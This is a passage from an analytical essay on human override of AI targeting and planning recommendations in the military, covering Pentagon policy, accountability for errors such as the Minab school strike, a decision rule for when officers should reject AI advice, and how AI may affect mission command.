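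The risk is real, but the evidence for the argument is thin. The pace of American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran shows the capacity to strike, but outsiders cannot tell whether restraint weakened without knowing how many lawful targets commanders chose to spare.

An officer who rejects a lawful target cannot rely on the law and has to rely on the commander's intent, for example by judging that killing forty conscripts in a barracks would not serve the operation's purpose. A headquarters that accepts only legal objections takes that judgement away from its officers, which is hard to reconcile with mission command.

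### Directive 3000.09 and the software it omits

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued the Pentagon's main policy in this area, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Much of the 2023 version would help a person who wants to override a machine. Weapon interfaces must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and must give clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break off or prompt the operator for more input. The services must certify that operators have been trained. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as supervised defence of bases and ships against incoming fire.

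None of this applies to software that only advises. The think tank IAPS argues that this gap rests on a "flawed presumption" that such software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the force. According to IAPS, the software has already structured the choice before that person sees it. The memo proposes extending the directive, naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and having operators carefully review every such target at each stage. It would also require legal review of decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare", the category that states already review when they acquire new weapons.

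The law of war and the rules of engagement govern a strike whatever software proposed it, so an officer who approves a Maven target has the same duties as one working from a paper map. The directive's omission matters for earlier steps, such as how thoroughly anyone tests the software, what its screen shows, and whether its users have trained on it.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a yearly review after that. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does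 not specify whether the directive should cover decision support.

Two of its provisions are relevant to override. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That definition would fit an officer rejecting a bad target. It also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that sentence concerns free speech, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not targeting errors.

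It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the revision, so the contents of any new version are unknown. The *DoW Directives* page of the Department of War, a name the Pentagon now also uses, still listed the January 2023 version in August, before the deadline. No credible report of a replacement had appeared by early December.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, says in the article that he is not very worried about revisions because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to pass a law establishing the human role in decisions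 about using force.

Committees in both houses have drafted such language in their defence bills for 2027. The House version would make the Pentagon write rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on force, including planning and the choice of munitions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would close the gap directly. Bill Bender, a retired general quoted there, supports oversight but expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions in time as the software improves. The Senate committee's text would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into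 law. The bill does not specify what that judgement would look like, according to NOTUS.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the directive's definitions rather than replace them. Better definitions will do little if programmes do not follow the policy. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog in which officials said that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

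### Britain and the 2023 Political Declaration

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers AI-enabled systems in general, including software that produces targeting lists, not only weapons. It requires the ministry to establish clear human responsibility for each system and to define how people will control it throughout its life. However, it does not explicitly give a lieutenant authority to reject a target.

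The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, has a similarly wide scope. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and mitigate automation bias. States should also keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and it has no provision protecting a person who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong.

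### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

An officer who honestly follows bad advice is rarely criminally liable. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts judge officers by what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. A lieutenant who approves a target from a system that the force has certified has a good claim to be judged by the same standard.

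Commanders can be criminally responsible if they do nothing when they know, or should conclude from the information they have, that subordinates are committing war crimes. But if every subordinate made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The state still owes compensation for violations by its forces. Suppliers seldom pay. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash, American contractors have had a defence against claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about.

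Most of the consequences for officers are therefore to their careers, and these fall unevenly.

| | The recommendation was sound | The recommendation was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The officer followed it | Nobody notices | The officer can point to the system and to everyone else who approved |
| The officer rejected it | The officer alone explains why the launcher got away | Often nobody learns that the override prevented harm |

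An officer who rejects good advice bears the blame alone, but may get no credit for rejecting bad advice, because the strike that would have hit the clinic never happened. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a target brings three times as much blame as wrongly approving one. An officer who cares only about blame will then reject a recommendation only if it is more than 75% likely to be wrong. Suppose also that hitting the clinic would be four times as bad as losing the launcher. An officer who cares only about harm would reject any recommendation more than 20% likely to be wrong. When the chance of error is between 20% and 75%, officers who protect themselves approve strikes that they ought to stop. In a force that punishes every civilian death and forgives every lost target, the incentive reverses, and officers will reject too many recommendations.

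There is civilian evidence for this imbalance. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the system advised standard treatment, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. When it advised unusual treatment, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no comparable protection. Participants were acting as jurors, and a board of colonels may judge differently. If the board judges as they did, accepting the system's advice would sometimes protect an officer from blame, but rejecting it would not.

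### The nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft.

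One objection to Elish's argument is that the operators and pilots did make serious mistakes, and bad equipment does not excuse all of them. Meeting this objection requires a way to tell deserved blame from misplaced blame, and the five conditions for effective override provide one. It is fair to blame a lieutenant who met all five and did not look, but if the lieutenant had 72 seconds and no image date, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the work that way.

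Armed forces also have a stronger tradition than airlines or power companies of holding superiors responsible for what their subordinates do. After an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the U.S. military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including a general. It prosecuted nobody because it judged the strike unintentional. Blame extended well beyond the aircrew, although many critics thought the penalties far too light.

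Experiments partly support Elish. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when only the driver or only the car erred, people put more blame on the one that erred. When both erred, people blamed the car less than the driver. In many targeting failures, both the software and a human err, because the software passes on an outdated database entry and the reviewer misses it, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

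The hardest objection is that, in practice, if operators are not responsible, blame can spread so thinly over programmers, analysts and commanders that nobody answers for the result. The IAPS proposal to name one person for each engagement would prevent that, but it could also build the crumple zone into policy if the person named is always the most junior officer who approved it. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command", naming the operator first. A force that names an accountable person should choose someone senior enough to slow the work down, because whoever sets the pace largely determines whether anyone below can override the AI.

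## When a subordinate has good reason to override

Even an officer who expected no blame for either mistake would have to judge how much doubt justifies an override. Officers who reject every recommendation they doubt will let many launchers escape, but those who wait for proof that a recommendation is wrong will sometimes hit a clinic. Doctors face much the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill, and medicine's standard rule for such decisions applies to AI recommendations with few changes.

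### The decision rule

Here, a recommendation is wrong if an officer who knew all the facts would not carry it out. A recommended strike on a genuine launcher can be wrong, for instance, because it would kill too many patients next door. We write p for the chance that the recommendation is right in this kind of case, before accounting for anything the officer adds. If 95 in 100 recommended strikes on launchers are right, p is 0.95, and the odds that a given one is wrong are (1 − p)/p, which is 5 to 95, or about 0.053.

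L is how many times likelier the officer's own evidence is if the recommendation is wrong than if it is right. Suppose the lieutenant remembers a patrol mentioning a clinic. If such remarks turn up in half of the cases where a strike would be wrong and in one in twenty of those where it would be right, L is 0.5/0.05, or 10. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) multiply the odds of disease before a test by a ratio of this kind to get the odds after it. Here, a 5% chance that the recommendation is wrong corresponds to odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 0.53, or a chance of about 34%.

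Following the recommendation does harm only if it is wrong, and rejecting it does harm only if it is right. The officer should therefore override when the chance of its being wrong, times the cost of following a wrong recommendation, exceeds the chance of its being right, times the cost of rejecting a right one. Rearranged, that is:

(1 − p)/p × L > cost of rejecting a right recommendation ÷ cost of following a wrong one

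If a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a missed one, the right-hand side is 0.2. The lieutenant's 0.53 is higher, so the lieutenant should hold fire. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1 and the strike should go ahead. In the five-to-one case, rejecting the advice is the better choice even though the advice is probably correct and rejecting it will look foolish about two times in three.

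Few officers can put a number on how bad a patient's death or a launcher's escape would be. Nixon and colleagues address the same difficulty in medicine by starting from the probability and working out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify treatment. In one example, a woman has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would make sense only if failing to treat her were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, and they judge that it is not. The ratio is 1/0.53, or 1.9, for the lieutenant, who therefore only has to decide whether hitting the clinic would be about twice as bad as losing the launcher.

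The table gives the same break-even figure for other values. This figure is how many times worse a wrong strike must be than a missed one before an officer should reject the recommendation.

| Chance the recommendation is right (p) | No evidence of the officer's own (L = 1) | Weak evidence (L = 3) | Fairly strong evidence (L = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 19 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
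| 99% | 99 | 33 | 9.9 |

The answer depends heavily on p, so for advice about the enemy's plans, where officers have no track record to consult, the rule gives a range at best. Nobody will do the arithmetic with only 72 seconds to decide, but the rule is still useful for training and for working out in advance which kinds of doubt should stop which kinds of strike.

Under mission command, the superior should tell subordinates how to weigh the possible harms against each other. A commander gives lieutenants some of this guidance by writing that the population's goodwill matters more than the speed of the advance. Officers already seem to weigh harms this way. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended partly on how they balanced harm to civilians and soldiers against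 mission success. This weighing applies only to attacks that would be lawful.

Fear of blame should not affect either side of the ratio, but it does. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models it as an extra loss to decision-makers when they depart from the machine's recommendation and make an error.

### Evidence the system has already used

The rule goes wrong if an officer counts evidence that p already includes. Suppose an analyst doubts a "launcher" label because the image is blurred. If the model had the same image, and its 95% record comes from images just as blurred, then the blur is about as likely whether the label is right or wrong. So L is about 1, and rejecting the label because of the blur counts the blur twice.

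An officer can also make the opposite error, becoming more confident because the software agrees when both have relied on the same database entry. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who counts key test results twice, not realising that the AI recommendation already reflects them.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of treating overlapping evidence as independent. In the model, a person and an AI each hold some pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. A person who combines the two sets correctly never does worse for having the AI, but one who treats them as independent can do worse than they would alone. If that person gives the AI's evidence full weight, this can happen once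 the overlap passes one half, provided the AI is weak enough. A headquarters that wants useful overrides should therefore give its reviewers a source of information the software lacks, such as a radio link to the patrol, rather than a larger display of the same data.

The strike on the school in Minab seems to have been a case of this kind. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who relied on out-of-date records would have had little reason to question the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. More reviewers reading the same records would have left L at about 1. The same problem arises when several echelons share one system.

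An analyst can still add information by reading the same image better than the model does. L falls to 1 only when the system has extracted everything that the person can from the evidence.

### Waiting for another look

The lieutenant can also wait for another drone pass, which is often better than either striking or rejecting the strike immediately. Suppose the pass takes ten minutes, there is a 10% chance that the launcher drives off in the meantime, and the new images lead to the right decision nine times in ten. Letting a launcher escape counts as a loss of 1, and a wrongful strike as a loss of 5. If there is a 34% chance that the recommendation is wrong, the expected loss is 1.7 for striking now and 0.66 for rejecting the strike outright. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.30, including both the wrongful strikes that the second look fails to prevent and the genuine launchers that get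 away.

Waiting is the best option even if the two mistakes are equally bad. The expected losses are then 0.34 for striking, 0.66 for rejecting and 0.16 for waiting, so the lieutenant should check first, even though the simple rule would have approved the advice. At a ratio of five to one, waiting remains better than rejecting until the chance of losing the launcher reaches about 71%.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the general form of this for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat at once if it is above a higher one, and run a test only if it is between the two. In the lieutenant's case, if a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a missed one, the second drone pass is worthwhile when the chance of error is between about 4% and 62%. The ordinary 5% doubt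 about any recommendation is just inside that range, so a routine second look is worthwhile even without a report of a clinic, provided a drone is available and the target is unlikely to move.

A check is worth making only if the result could change the decision, as *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* points out about testing for tuberculosis. Another pass over the warehouse roof is useless if a clinic and a store look the same from above, but a call to the patrol might establish which it is. Changing the recommendation can also be better than accepting or rejecting it. For example, using a smaller bomb that would spare the building next door would make a mistake much less harmful.

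### Grounds for doubt

A fresh local observation is usually the strongest ground for an override. A company commander who can see that the bridge on the recommended route has collapsed has evidence that would almost never appear if the route were sound. L is then in the hundreds, which outweighs any realistic record of past accuracy. If the commander saw the bridge after the system's last update, the system cannot have used that observation. Most observations are weaker, and officers can test them by asking how often they would see the same thing when the recommendation was right.

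Conditions unlike those in the training data lower p, the chance that a label is right. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and at under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since, and accuracy over all objects is not quite the same as the chance that a given label is right. But if labels made in a snowstorm were right 30% of the time, the odds against each one would be 2.3 to 1 before an analyst checked it. If wrongly accepting a label were as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the analyst should reject such a label unless there is separate evidence for it.

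Deception also undermines p, because the enemy chooses the cases the model has to classify. An army that knows what the model looks for can park inflatable launchers in a field, and a 95% record against real launchers is little evidence of how the model will handle decoys. The signs of a decoy are often mundane, such as no wheel tracks, no crew, no engine heat, or three days in the same spot. Camouflage causes the opposite error, missed targets. Livingstone quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. An empty screen is therefore weak evidence that a road is clear, and a company commander who has seen movement in the trees has good reason to act even though the system has flagged nothing.

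Old data is more often a reason to check a recommendation than to reject it outright, since most buildings do not change their use in a given year. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's labelling of the Minab school as a military target dated from when the building belonged to a neighbouring naval base, although a fence had separated the two by 2016. The record's age was apparently known. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, even though the targeting platform itself contained the alerts.

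A change in the commander's intent can make a recommendation wrong even when its facts are correct. For example, a system might rank a bridge as the top target because destroying it would cut the enemy's supplies, when the brigade commander has just decided to cross it tomorrow. Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that the military advantage of an attack shifts constantly with tactical and strategic goals, which makes it hard for AI systems to assess. Under mission command, subordinates are well placed to catch such errors because they know the purpose of the operation, whereas the software has only the objectives that somebody entered, which may be out of date.

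A feeling that something is off is harder to classify. Some officers' hunches carry information, but only a record of how they turned out can show whose. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at identifying what mattered in the additional information. A force that logged the reasons for overrides and what the target proved to be could estimate L for its own people.

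### Judging a policy of review

A commander deciding whether to let a whole staff override the system has to look at many cases together. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 strikes, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong. Reviewers reject 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but they also reject 95 of the 950 right ones.

| | Strike goes ahead | Reviewers reject the strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
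| Recommendation was right | 855 | 95 |
| Recommendation was wrong | 20 | 30 |

The review cuts the number of wrongful strikes from 50 to 20, but it also adds 95 missed strikes. Three out of four overrides are mistakes, and the number of right decisions falls from 950 to 885. The review is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as bad as a missed one. Many commanders would easily accept that ratio for strikes near civilians. They might not accept it for a drone attack on an empty truck, or in air defence, where a missed target can sink the ship.

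Review takes time, and if 2% of the remaining 855 good targets escape during it, the force loses another 17 and the ratio rises to about 3.7. Reviewers may also catch fewer than 30 of the 50 errors, since participants in a test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions they saw. But the calculation treats every rejection as final. If reviewers can hold a target for a second look, they will recover many of the 95 good targets they rejected.

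Commanders can lower the break-even ratio more by reducing needless rejections than by demanding more vigilance. If reviewers caught all 50 errors but still rejected 95 good targets, the ratio would fall to 1.9. If they still caught only 30 errors but halved the needless rejections, it would fall to 1.6. One way to halve them is to require a specific reason, but not proof, for each override.

Review is harder to justify when the system is more accurate. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and reviewers performed at the same rates, they would stop 6 wrongful strikes and 99 good ones. For review to be worthwhile, a wrongful strike would have to be at least 16.5 times as bad as a missed good one. Reviewers would need better evidence, or the force would need to limit review to the cases with the highest stakes.

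It also matters whether people see the AI's advice before they judge. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people the advice with having a person and the AI judge separately and calling in a second person when they disagree. Separate judgement was more accurate across ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time, mainly because the tie-breakers tended to confirm correct AI answers that people with an opinion of their own resisted. But people who saw the advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong. The comparison measures accuracy, which gives both kinds of error the same weight, so a force that fears wrongful strikes far more than missed ones might still prefer to show people the advice.

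### The case for deference

A commander could read these figures as a reason to forbid most overrides. Decades of research point the same way. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) quotes the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1986 that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". The studies favoured statistical prediction over expert judgement. Recent systems show the same pattern. Kong and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people answered exam questions with help from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model considerably weaker than newer ones. The model alone was right 88% of the time, and people using it were right 85% of the time. People followed the model in 70% of disagreements, while a rule that weighed both sides' reliability would have followed it in 92%.

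A further problem is that a brilliant plan can look like a blunder. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) give the example of Grant's 1863 plan to leave his supply lines and attack the Confederate city of Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman thought the plan reckless and predicted defeat, but he followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair compare the plan to a move that experts first took for a mistake, played by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They argue that the more original an AI system's advice is, the less its users will understand it. They also argue that explanations will not help, since a system can produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. If they are right, officers who reject whatever they do not understand will reject the most valuable advice.

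Hill and Blair are right that a plan's strangeness is poor evidence against it. Sherman's objections rested on the accepted principles of supply and concentration, which Grant knew as well as he did and had already taken into account, so Sherman's L in the rule was close to 1. L would have been very different if Sherman's scouts had found a fresh Confederate army across the line of march, and Grant would have wanted to hear about it at once. A subordinate should usually question a recommended plan and then defer if their only objection is that it is unorthodox, but they should not defer if they know a relevant fact that the system lacks.

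The examples also make unorthodox plans look better than they are. People remember Vicksburg because the plan worked, but other armies have marched away from their supplies with much worse results. Sherman had also watched Grant command and had reason to trust him, while no current system has a comparable record with campaign plans. AlphaGo's designers could let it play enormous numbers of games under fixed rules and count the wins, but nobody can replay a war to test a plan.

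A system can be better than people on average and still be worse in cases that people can identify beforehand. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, giving the radiologists no other information about the patients. The two groups were about equally good overall at diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung. But among the 148 patients (nearly 30%) for whom all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse, the radiologists did better than every algorithm on a measure that rewards telling sick patients from healthy ones.

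The published rates imply that 42 of those 148 patients had no collapse. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of them but also cleared 17 patients who did have a collapse. That radiologist's "no" therefore had an L of about 2.7, and overriding the algorithms whenever the radiologist disagreed would have raised the number of correct diagnoses only from 106 to 107. A second radiologist cleared 20 healthy patients and 29 sick ones, so following that radiologist would have lowered the number. The radiologists therefore added a little information, but it was worth using only where a false alarm did more harm than a missed case. The panel that decided which patients had a collapse also consisted of radiologists, which may have biased the results in their colleagues' favour.

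People can do this under ordinary working conditions as well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline with the help of a risk score that was sometimes miscalculated. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Callers tell hotline staff things that the score does not include.

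The claim that AI is better on average also needs evidence for the specific task. Sullivan allows that targeting systems may generally identify targets more accurately than human operators. But Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made American targeting more accurate or reduced harm. In one case, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor said he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home, though the U.S. military rejected his claim. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the dispute is about who was in it, and accuracy in detecting vehicles would not have helped anyone determine that.

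Hill and Blair propose that several independently developed AI systems check one another, as artillery units compare separately calculated firing data, so that people step in only when the systems disagree. This would catch many errors peculiar to one model, but it would have caught none of the 42 errors in the X-ray study, where eight algorithms trained on the same collection of images agreed on the wrong answer. Similarly, if all the systems relied on one old target database that listed a school as a naval building, they would agree on the error and no person would be called in to check.

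## How AI advice affects subordinate initiative

AI advice could help subordinates show disciplined initiative by giving a company commander analysis that once needed a brigade staff. It could also limit their initiative, because their superior may see the same advice and expect them to follow it. The U.S. Army treats this as an open research question, and the papers by student officers listed under it support both views. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, wrote that AI's effect on soldiers and commanders at the front was "still taking shape". Much of the evidence therefore comes from older digital systems, such as screens that show where every vehicle is.

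### The case that command will move upward

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, fear that automation will move decisions up to senior commanders and may end Auftragstaktik. They give four reasons. First, communications now reach almost everywhere, so a general can watch a distant unit and speak to it with little delay. Second, everyone from a squad to a regional command can see the same picture of the battle. Third, leaders want certainty, so they will use the control that the network offers, and commanders who once guided their subordinates will start directing each unit's movements. Fourth, AI will make combat so fast that centralising decisions will seem the only way to keep up, and leaders may trust the machine's answers without question instead of consulting their experienced staff. Intermediate commanders would then have little left to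 decide.

The premise about leaders' behaviour has the best support. McMullen (2020), in *Tyranny of the Immediate*, a Canadian staff-college paper on pre-AI digital command systems, describes an American unit at a checkpoint in Iraq that began moving to help a nearby unit that had just come under attack. A headquarters three levels up called to ask why the soldiers were moving and ordered them to stay put. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian Army officers, from majors to a major general. One said that mission command and micromanagement "tend to go hand-in-hand", and another complained that the people with the most authority to decide knew the least about the situation.

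The premise that everyone sees the same picture is weaker. At the time of those interviews, the Australian Army did not regularly track its companies and platoons digitally, and its combat radios carried about one ten-thousandth of the data of a 4G phone connection. Networks have improved since, but an enemy will try to jam them. Even a perfect display of every vehicle leaves out much of what a soldier on the spot notices, such as a suddenly empty village street.

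Simonetti and Tripodi's own historical comparison is also evidence against the idea that delegation must end. In 1940 the German 7th Panzer Division had great freedom in France, and its headquarters lacked the technology to control it in detail. In 2003 the whole chain of command watched the U.S. 1st Marine Division advance through Iraq and could have directed it closely, but the division's commander kept his autonomy because his superiors chose not to interfere. Once a network makes close control possible, delegation depends on senior commanders' self-restraint, which is less reliable than an inability to interfere.

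### The case that AI can equip subordinates

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* starts from the opposite premise, that cyberattacks and jamming will disrupt communications. It therefore proposes that frontline units carry AI on their own equipment (edge AI). A platoon could then analyse what its sensors detect and act within the commander's intent without waiting for headquarters. Headquarters would keep larger models for planning campaigns, and the force would tighten or loosen central control as the operation required.

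Whether AI empowers subordinates depends on command culture, and above all on trust between echelons. The article predicts that Western armies will use AI this way because they have a long tradition of delegation. But it cites the French Army's observation that some centralising digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". It also predicts that junior leaders under time pressure will follow AI recommendations without much scrutiny.

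Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want headquarters to have all the data and tactical units to receive only a short selection, presented as options rather than directives, instead of both sharing one picture. In their example, a battalion commander gets one message instead of forty updates about collapsed bridges. The message reports that the main supply route is compromised and that the system recommends another. They cite research in which more information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse. Short messages also get through on a weak radio link.

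The forty updates may contain the battalion commander's only grounds for disagreeing. If engineers repaired the crucial bridge an hour ago, someone who sees only the summary cannot know that the advice is out of date. The scheme also gives the most data to the people most tempted to interfere. Matei and Reed concede that it could tempt leaders "to hover over every tactical decision", but they offer only the goal of careful integration, without a safeguard.

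In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander reads drone and satellite data directly, picks out the ground that protects the flank and sends a platoon there. Algorithms propose where to engage the enemy, and the platoon leaders refine the proposals. Jensen and Kwon think delegation will survive if officers have studied the same cases and practised decisions together, so that a brief order is enough. They say the U.S. Army was some way from this in 2025, since it offered few tactical decision games that used AI and required no online training in tactics.

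| Source | Communications | Trust | Who sees the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simonetti and Tripodi | Links work almost everywhere | Leaders trust the machine and supervise their subordinates closely | Everyone shares one picture |
| *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* | The enemy may disrupt links, so units need their own AI | Trust between echelons decides the outcome | Headquarters has the wide view and units analyse their own data |
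| Matei and Reed | Links may carry only short messages | Soldiers learn to trust the AI, and the force measures whether they do | Headquarters sees everything and units see a selection |
| Jensen and Kwon | Networks connect units to drones and satellites | Trust grows from education and practice | The company commander sees the sensor data directly |

Neads and colleagues think automation could either increase or reduce subordinates' initiative. If it makes junior units more capable, their superiors may delegate more. Generals may also have to call less often, because radio transmissions reveal a headquarters' position, and one officer assumed that a unit would have ten minutes to live once the enemy saw it. But where superiors lack trust, automation may make existing micromanagement worse.

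The record of earlier technology favours the pessimists, who expect AI to reduce subordinates' initiative. McMullen cites evidence from Iraq and the 2006 Lebanon war that superiors used new digital networks to control their subordinates, and sometimes their subordinates' subordinates. In 2003 the British military theorist Jim Storr had expected such networks to bring a "renaissance" of mission command. The optimists about AI, too, mostly describe what an army could do with it. Given this record, an army that installs AI without changing its command habits should expect more control from above.

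### Departures that a superior can see

With older tracking systems, a brigade commander could see that a company had left the main road but had no recommended route to compare its path with. If the screen also shows the AI's recommended route, any departure from it looks like a mistake, and the company commander has to defend the decision against the AI's score before anyone knows how it will turn out.

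Some of the Australian officers expected this to deter overrides because they feared that an officer who rejected the computer's advice would be unable to show a court why human judgement had been better. The retired Marine general James Mattis, whom McMullen quotes, uses the phrase "Mother May I" timidity for the wider habit of asking permission before acting when headquarters is watching. According to Major Salvatore Corrado's thesis on the U.S. Army's list, senior commanders who watch the data feel compelled to step in when a junior deviates even slightly from what they expected, and the junior gradually loses the habit of deciding.

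Matei and Reed propose measuring trust by how often commanders adopt the system's recommendations. This could further discourage commanders from rejecting its advice. If a brigade compares its companies by adoption rate, a company commander has an incentive not to object to a recommended route, even with good reason to reject it. The rate alone also would not measure how well commanders' trust matches the system's reliability.

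Visibility also has benefits, since a brigade commander who sees a company turn off the road can warn its neighbours and move artillery to support it. The effect on initiative depends largely on whether brigade first calls to offer help or to demand an explanation.

### Intent that has changed

The filters that select what subordinates see can keep serving a purpose the commander has dropped, just as a ranking can in the case of the bridge that the brigade has decided to cross. In the scheme Matei and Reed favour, a commander sets three to five priority questions and the software searches incoming data for the answers. Suppose a brigade commander asks on Monday about enemy tanks and usable bridges. On Tuesday refugees fill the main road, and the commander decides that keeping them out of the fighting matters more than speed. Until the staff rewrite the questions, the companies' screens will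 keep showing tanks and bridges and may omit the refugees.

Human subordinates also act on a commander's old intent when nobody tells them it has changed. But a captain who meets refugees can often guess what the brigade commander would now want.

Initiative also tends to start with something nobody thought to ask about. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which U.S. Army strategists in training wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or the output of the language model they used, GPT-4o. The episode shows that an assistant can miss the same thing its users miss, which is a problem for a subordinate who relies on it to notice what the plan left out. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude more broadly that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent, but one classroom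 episode cannot support so general a claim.

### The same model at every echelon

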